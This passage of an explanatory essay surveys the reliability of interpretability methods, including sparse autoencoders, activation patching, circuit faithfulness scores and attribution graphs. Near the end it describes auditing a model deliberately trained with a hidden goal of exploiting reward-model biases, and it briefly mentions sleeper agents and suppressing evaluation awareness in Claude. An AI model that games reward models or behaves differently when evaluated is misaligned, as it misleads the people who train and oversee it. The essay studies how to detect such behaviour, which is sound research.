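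In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using SAEs with up to 34 million features. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The company let the public talk to this version, "Golden Gate Claude", for one day.

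The demonstration is much better evidence than an example panel because it intervenes on the model. But the feature was set to ten times its maximum, so we learn little about what it does at ordinary strength. The demonstration also didn't show that an SAE was necessary, since subtracting one set of average activations from another, as in the sleeper-agent work, might have produced a similar direction.

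Anthropic acknowledged that the dictionary was incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding all of the model's features with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model did. They also found features related to deception and dangerous topics, and warned readers not to conclude too much from their existence.

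### Why "loss recovered" flatters

A common way to grade an SAE is to put its reconstructions into the network in place of the real activations and see how much worse the predictions become. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered":

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

L is the network's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstructions, and L₀ is its loss when every activation at that point is set to zero.

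Suppose the network's loss is 2 with its original activations, 2.5 with the SAE's reconstructions, and 12 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 9.5 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 95%. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activations damages the network so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. If the baseline were the average activation, with a loss of 4, the same SAE would score only 75%.

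The increase in loss from 2 to 2.5 is easier to judge when converted into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Suppose cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss of models of this kind by 0.25. The increase of 0.5 is then equivalent to two such cuts, so with the SAE inserted, the network predicts text about as well as a model trained with 1% of the compute, even though the score is still 95%.

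OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that passing GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features reduced performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. OpenAI also said that many of the features fired with no clear pattern, and that mapping all of GPT-4's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* calls the zero baseline "really weak" and recommends recovering more than 90% of the loss. It reports that the SAE Bricken and colleagues mainly analysed recovered about 79%.

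The compute scale also has drawbacks. Researchers need results from smaller models to draw the curve, and an SAE on a part of the network that hardly affects the loss will score well even if it reconstructs activations badly. A perfect score wouldn't prove much either, because a dictionary made of the original neurons would get one.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Randomising a network's weights, the check that revealed flaws in some heat-map methods, also works for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues tried it in 2023 on their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers couldn't interpret most of the others. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone could account for.

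Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the check with automated scores on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers
- a model with random weights but its original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
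- the model as it stood before training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them. They then gave the model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the feature had fired on those tokens. In most settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, and both were well above the control. Sixteen example features from the largest trained model had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.99, while four from the control had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.57, close to chance.

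Random networks can score well because they still process a given word consistently. Every "small", for example, enters as the same vector, and random layers transform it in roughly the same way each time. An SAE can therefore easily find a feature for "small", whereas the control has no consistent vector to find.

The examples also show how poor the labels can be. One feature from a random network fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described people or entities with authority over something. A feature from the trained model fired on mentions of Procter & Gamble in all five of its examples, but its label described short word fragments. A person would have understood both features better from the examples alone.

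Heap and colleagues separated trained from random networks by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate labels. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. An average label score doesn't show this difference, because a label like "fires on the word small" is easy to get right.

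The researchers narrowed their claim as they revised the paper. It was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and they suggested in an early version that SAEs provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version accepted for a 2026 conference is called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In it, they say that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random ones lack, but they object to treating a high average score as proof. This narrower claim is better supported, because their own measure of spread differed between trained and random models.

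### Random parts inside the SAE

Another way to build a baseline is to randomise part of the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on artificial data. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

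The researchers then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B, with three kinds of restriction. A "frozen decoder" kept the random directions it started with, and a "frozen encoder" kept its random rules for when each feature fires. A "soft-frozen" decoder could change its directions as long as their cosine similarity to the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

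| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test checks whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on label accuracy, and the fully trained version scored 0.90. Another test measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. Even the fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on this test, with both scoring 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

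These baselines are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. The two fully frozen versions also had a trained half, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. The results are a good reason not to treat label accuracy and single-feature tests as proof that a dictionary is meaningful. They don't show that a trained SAE is no better than a random one, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

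### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE's weights start from random values set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the network's own list of concepts, changing the seed should make little difference to the features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They matched the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a match as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

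Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had a label score of 0.87, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. Features that appeared under more seeds tended to have better labels, though. Older SAEs with the activity penalty had more features in common with each other than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap of more than 90%. Overlap increased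 with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less discouraging account of the disagreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across many models and SAE designs, they found that stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

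They also found that groups of unstable features could cover the same region of activation space under different seeds, even when no individual features matched. For example, two SAEs might both find the plane containing the circle of weekdays described earlier but describe positions in it with different sets of directions, neither of which would be the correct one.

This is only partly reassuring for a safety audit. A feature that hardly affects predictions on ordinary text could still matter on the rare prompt an auditor cares about. An auditor who searches one dictionary for a deception feature and finds none has learned little about the model, since training with another seed might have produced one. Training several SAEs with different seeds and searching each would at least show how much the result depends on the seed.

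### Results against simple probes

If SAE features matched the network's concepts, classifiers built from them should need fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar data. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They used four difficult conditions: few training examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

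SAE probes did best on some datasets, but with 113 datasets any reasonable method will do best on a few. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from the ordinary methods alone and then with SAE probes included. Including SAE probes gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding mislabelled data and misleading correlations, two uses for which SAEs had looked promising.

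Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

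The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions. That probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information the probe needed, so choosing better features wouldn't have solved the whole problem.

The team cut back its SAE research as a result. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, members of the team wrote that they spent much of 2024 on SAEs and made slower progress than they could have. They had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error was acceptable for any purpose. They had also predicted that SAE probes, being interpretable, would generalise better, but this proved largely false. They now recommend trying the simplest methods first.

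*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's attempt to suppress evaluation awareness in a Claude model, where adding or subtracting a direction worked better than more complex methods. The pivot is a judgement about where to spend effort, and the team acknowledged internal disagreement over how much room to leave for curiosity-driven research.

### SAEs as a way of finding hypotheses

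All of these tests used concepts that somebody had already defined and labelled. This favours ordinary probes, which can train on the labels directly. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find something nobody thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends SAEs for this reason, as a powerful tool for "unsupervised discovery", but advises researchers who already know what they are looking for to build a dataset instead.

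In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found SAE features that fired on people and places a model could recall facts about, and others that fired on ones it couldn't. Strengthening the "unknown" features made the model refuse questions it could answer, and strengthening the "known" ones made it fabricate facts about unfamiliar names. The researchers got their hypothesis from the SAE and tested it by intervening on the features. That test would have been just as informative if the features had been mediocre at detecting which names were familiar to the model.

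Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts but poor at acting on known ones, and that this distinction explains most of the conflicting results. Some of the same researchers had built a tool called HypotheSAEs, which trains an SAE on vectors representing whole texts. It picks the features that best predict an outcome, such as which headlines people click on, and has a language model describe them. On real datasets it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as recent methods that asked language models for hypotheses directly, and it used far less computing power. Researchers can check these findings about headlines and readers on new data without knowing whether the features match anything the network uses. A claim about the network itself would still need an intervention like Ferrando's.

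## Circuit diagrams and interventions

Ferrando and colleagues intervened on individual features. A claim based on a circuit diagram is larger, because it covers many components and the connections between them. The most studied circuit in a language model concerns a small task. The model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

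GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called an MLP. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the heads that make the model choose "Mary". Their measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35).

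They started at the answer and worked backwards with a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice.
2. Replace one head's output in the original run with its output from the other run, but only along paths that reach the answer without passing through another head.
3. Record how far the logit difference falls, averaged over many sentences.
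4. Do this for every head, then look in the same way for the heads that feed the ones just found.

The first round picked out three heads in layers 9 and 10, which attend mostly to "Mary". Wang and his co-authors called them name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads made the right answer less likely.

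The next round found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers' attention away from "John". Another round found heads that detect whether "John" has occurred before. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, but it describes a simple method: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" should lead it to make more errors. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They admit that somebody could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. Still, a mistaken account could easily have failed this test.

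### What the diagram leaves out

The diagram contains attention heads but no MLPs, because the researchers didn't include MLPs in their search. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The diagram also doesn't show why the heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John".

Fixed boxes and arrows are also a poor guide to what happens when part of the network fails. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. An auditor who disabled the name movers and saw little change might wrongly conclude that they did nothing. Someone who disabled a circuit for deception could make the more dangerous mistake of assuming that no other component would take its place.

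Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness by disabling everything outside it, and 87% of the logit difference remained. They disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name to choose but keeps the information that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero would remove both, and could also disrupt later components that depend on the usual value.

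A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit is complete. If a network has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, either will score perfectly on its own. The researchers therefore disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the researchers chose heads at random or one group at a time. But a search for the most damaging combination found one that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the answer, was at least as faithful as the full circuit.

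### Intervention and correlation

A probe can show only a correlation, whereas activation patching can test whether the network uses an activation. For example, suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one component's activation with the same component's activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model answers "Paris", the replaced activation must have caused the change, because the researchers changed nothing else.

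But the experiment shows what the network does with the replacement activation, which the network may never produce by itself. This is especially likely when researchers replace only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction.

### An effect from neurons that play no part

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that such a patch can work perfectly on neurons that have no role in the computation. They first released the argument in 2023, with a toy network much like the following one. For an input x, three hidden neurons have activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, x, 0), and the output is h₁ + 2h₃. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from h₁. The output does not depend on h₂. It would change with h₃, but h₃ is always zero.

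Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 carries the value of x, and patches along it to change the network's answer for x = 1 into its answer for x = 3:

1. For x = 1 the activations are (1, 1, 0), and their component along the direction is 1/√2.
2. For x = 3 they are (3, 3, 0), with a component of 3/√2.
3. Raising the component from 1/√2 to 3/√2 means moving 2/√2 along the direction, which adds (0, 1, 1).
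4. The patched activations are (1, 2, 1), so the output is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

The patch gives exactly the answer for x = 3, and it would work equally well for any other pair of inputs, yet h₁ is still 1. The patch takes the difference between the two runs from h₂, which the output ignores, and uses it to switch on h₃, which is the same in both runs. Patching h₂ or h₃ alone leaves the output at 1, and so does replacing both neurons completely, which gives (1, 3, 0). Only the mixed direction works, and it does so by setting h₃ to 1, a value that no input produces.

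Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used a program to find the direction that, when patched, most strongly pushes the model toward the wrong name. They ran it on the MLP in layer 8 and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

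| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, as in the toy network, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching everything does not help. The residual stream results do not follow this pattern. The researchers recommend searching the residual stream because no information can bypass it as h₁ bypassed the patch. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing anything the MLP has learned.

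They repeated the experiment with facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They could make it output the Colosseum's city, Rome, for the Eiffel Tower by patching a direction in MLPs that did not seem to be involved in recalling the fact. Every such patch has the same effect as some small change to the MLP's weights, so successfully editing a fact in a layer is weak evidence that the layer stored it. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits worked whether or not the fact seemed to be stored in the edited layer.

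### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real features of how a network's activations are arranged. The inputs make activations vary in many directions, and there is no reason to expect later layers to respond to all of them.

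They also showed that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction look bad. In the toy network, the obvious good direction is (1, 0, 0), because the network uses h₁ to produce its output. Patching along it changes the output from 1 to 3. But the output responds only to changes along (1, 0, 2), and the part of (1, 0, 0) in that direction is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with this part alone raises the output to only 1.4, which is 20% of the original effect. The misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it scores better on this test than the good one. Stretching the shortened directions back to length 1 would restore the full effect for both, so the test still would not distinguish them.

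Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from real models weak. The MLP patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. They argue that the logit difference exaggerates small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half even though the answer doesn't change. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues also fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so there was no reason to expect it to represent anything general.

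The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and his co-authors reran the search, their interventions changed the model's answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. Both groups also agree that directions of the disputed kind are common. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticised.

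They still disagree about whether such a direction is a discovery or a mistake, and the answer partly depends on what the direction is used for. Someone who only wants to control the model can use any direction that works reliably, but anyone claiming that the model uses the direction to reach its decisions must also show that the network sets the value itself in normal use. The misleading direction in the toy network fails that requirement. It is less clear how to check this in a large model, because the proposed test can reject a good direction, as it did in the toy network.

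### Moving a head's activation to another prompt

Researchers often say that a head has a role, such as choosing addition. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separated four kinds of evidence for such statements:

- Disabling the head damages the behaviour.
- A probe can read the relevant information from it.
- Restoring its original activation repairs the damage.
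- Moving its activation into another prompt makes the model carry out the first prompt's operation there.

Quirke studied three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of problem: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. In one case, disabling five heads in a Qwen model damaged its answers about clock times. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and the selected heads contained readable information about the task. Many papers would have assigned the head a role on this evidence, without further tests.

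Quirke then moved the head's activation from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. The answer to the addition problem became about 3.4 times as probable, but an activation from a prompt with the same operation as the target made that answer about 3.8 times as probable. The head had carried general context from one prompt to the other, not addition in particular, although the first result alone looks like a successful transfer.

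The main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests while the model was reading the prompt but failed the fourth. In some cases the activation had almost no effect, and in others the controls had as much effect as the real transfer.

A transfer test can also fail because the method isn't sensitive enough. Quirke checked for this by adding a direction already known to represent a task. Qwen's success rate rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but the same direction had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that the models have a transferable representation of the operation. The full test also covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem.

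### Averages and choices behind a faithfulness score

The figure of 87% for the name circuit is an average, and opposite errors can cancel in an average. A circuit that scored 180% on half the sentences and −6% on the other half would also average 87%, although it would match the model on none of them. (Above 100%, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, and below zero it prefers the wrong one.)

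Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores varied widely between sentences. The middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent. Such extreme scores are possible because the calculation divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the model barely prefers the right name, with a difference of 0.01, and the circuit's difference is 2, the score is 20,000%. Scores were also consistently higher when the first name in the sentence was the repeated one.

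There are two ways to average such scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Adding up each set of differences before dividing gives 6/7, or 86%. Scoring each sentence separately gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. The original study used the first method, and the second gives the name circuit a substantially higher score.

The score also depends on how researchers ablate, or disable, components. They can disable whole heads or single connections, at every word or only at the positions the circuit specifies. They can replace an activation with zero, an average or the activation from another prompt. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. For the name circuit, using activations from another prompt gave lower scores than using averages. Disabling components at every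 word also lowered the scores.

Disabling single connections raised the scores. When the researchers did this only at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well above 100%. This result is the most troubling because that version of the test most closely matches the original diagram.

Some of these choices change what the test measures, as well as the score. The researchers showed this on a tiny network compiled from a known program, so its true circuit should have been beyond dispute. The network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the activation is replaced with zero instead, the network loses the information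 about position, and the connection counts as essential.

Both answers are correct. For the name task, ablation with zeros tests how the model determines both that a name should come next and which name it should be, while ablation with averages tests only how it chooses the name. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless it is reported with the type of ablation and the reason for choosing it.

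### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much such choices matter when someone turns a circuit into a statement for regulators, such as the technical documentation the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Two competent analysts who study the same model with the same software should reach compatible conclusions.

In the study, dated 12 August 2026, Mahale returned to GPT-2 small and the name task and varied seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of ablation, the score, the size threshold and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications, but one discovery method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561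 each gave a circuit.

A fixed program, not a language model, converted each circuit into a claim about which layers dominated it (early, middle or late) and how widely it was spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two specifications picked at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of the results), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%).

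The circuits themselves also had little in common. In the median pair, 4% of the connections found in either circuit were in both.

Mahale proposes a criterion for when such a claim is fit to file. The filer lists the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and counts how often each claim occurs across the specifications. At a tolerance of α, the most common claim must have a share of at least 1 − α. The loosest tolerance in the study, α = 0.2, requires a share of 80%, but the most common claim had 41.1%. A claim with a share of 95% would pass at α = 0.05, and fewer than 10% of pairs of specifications would then produce different claims.

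Regulators might hope to solve the problem by standardising one of the choices. The table shows how many pairs would still differ.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Score used to evaluate the circuit | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts used for comparison | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
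| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

Circuit size matters more than any of these, although it is a result of the analysis, not a choice. Among discovered circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 42.3% for size-matched random circuits. Discovered circuits are more stable than random ones, and Mahale says explicitly that they carry information. But the comparison includes 2,692 very large circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same claim. Among the smallest circuits, with 10 connections, 45% of pairs differed.

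Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory, but they may describe different parts of one mechanism. The circuit that Wang et al. found runs from heads that detect repetition to name movers in later layers, so a small circuit might contain only the last steps, while a large one includes everything that feeds them. Mahale has some evidence against this explanation. If the circuits were all parts of one mechanism, they should tend to succeed on the same sentences, but their agreement was hardly better than chance (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Among circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs also disagreed about which layers dominated.

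Some of the disagreement may also come from specifications that measure different things, as the two tests of the tiny network did. But this can't explain all of it, since 70.1% of pairs still disagreed when the type of ablation was fixed. The results are also skewed toward one of the four scores, which accounts for 52% of the circuits because most circuits evaluated with the other three were rejected.

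The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't run it when the paper appeared. The criterion may be more useful than the percentages, although it measures agreement rather than truth. Analysts who all made the same mistake would pass it. A filer could also make it easier to pass by listing only a narrow range of specifications, but would at least have to publish that range. The underlying problem is one of identifiability, since several explanations may satisfy the same criteria.

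### Attribution graphs

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit diagrams for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each diagram, called an attribution graph, covers a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to examples from poetry to arithmetic.

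The researchers trace a "replacement model" rather than the original network directly. To build it, they train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute it for the network's MLPs. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the MLPs instead of reconstructing activations. Its features are easier to interpret than neurons. The replacement model for Haiku has 30 million features. For a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

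For each prompt, they then add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs now match exactly, but only because of these corrections. The error terms can't be interpreted, so any influence that passes through them remains unexplained.

An arrow's strength is the activation of the feature where it starts, multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 contributes 1 to the next feature through a connection of weight 0.5. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw each group as one box.

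For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". The researchers tested this path in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses an intermediate step. The diagram also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

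Some of the interventions are less informative than others. To suppress features, the researchers often set them to a negative multiple of their usual activation, although features are normally zero or positive. This raises the same concern as setting h₃ to 1 in the toy network. Their method also guarantees that some effects on other features will match the graph. The researchers acknowledge this and treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

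More general checks had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first. They then made the same changes to the original model and to its corrected replacement. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of arrows are less trustworthy than short ones.

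Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it. This would be a serious gap in the name task, because the heads in layers 7 and 8 work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not why it didn't copy "John".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". The published examples are successes, which the researchers call a biased sample, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also call the simplified diagrams subjective. An auditor who needs to explain a particular harmful answer can't choose an easier prompt, so they should expect the method to fail more often than the published examples suggest.

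The method has nevertheless given useful results on a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One feature represented those biases, and it was active in all 100 short conversations the team tried, whatever their subject. The model had also learned to add a verse about the poem itself when it wrote poetry. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that it would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

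The team already knew what goal to look for, which made this easier than a real audit. The bias features also didn't fully explain the model's answers. When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, the strongest paths to that answer came from features for ordinary cooking, although suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

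## Testing findings against random networks and rival explanations

A search through thousands of activations can turn up impressive results by chance, a problem brain researchers ran into before interpretability researchers did. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They tested whether the signal in each of the scan's 8,064 voxels, or small blocks, differed between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen voxels passed the test, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Marked on a scan of the fish, they look like brain activity in response to the photographs.

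This kind of test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. The researchers set the threshold at 0.001, as many brain-imaging studies did. At that threshold, 8,064 tests on pure noise produce about eight false positives on average. The salmon scan had twice as many, but the software had smoothed the images. Smoothing makes neighbouring voxels similar, so false positives tend to come in groups. Many researchers also ignored clusters below a minimum size, but a simulation cited by Bennett and colleagues suggests this gave poor protection. With a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels, noise alone produced clusters almost every time.

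The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. Suppose a researcher takes 20 principal components from each of a model's 12 layers and tests whether each one correlates with some label. Of these 240 tests, 240 × 0.05 = 12 will on average look significant at the 5% level, even if no component is related to the label. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is above 99.999%. A heat map of the results would have about 12 bright squares, and a paper that discussed only those squares could sound convincing.

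The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value of at most 0.05/240, or about 0.0002. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/240, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. For the twelfth smallest p-value, the limit is 0.0025, whereas in pure noise that p-value is usually around 0.05.

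Bennett and colleagues corrected the salmon data with the Benjamini–Hochberg method and with one that limits the chance of any false positive. No voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the limit for both methods from 5% to 25%. Every major software package offered such corrections, but only 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used one, and only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session did.

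### Sentiment in an untrained network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues tested a version of BERT whose weights were all random. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

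The comparison with the salmon is imperfect. The salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, so correcting for multiple tests removed the whole result. A random network's activations do carry information about sentiment, because the network still processes each word consistently, as in the sparse autoencoder experiments. That information remains after correcting for multiple tests, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned something about sentiment.

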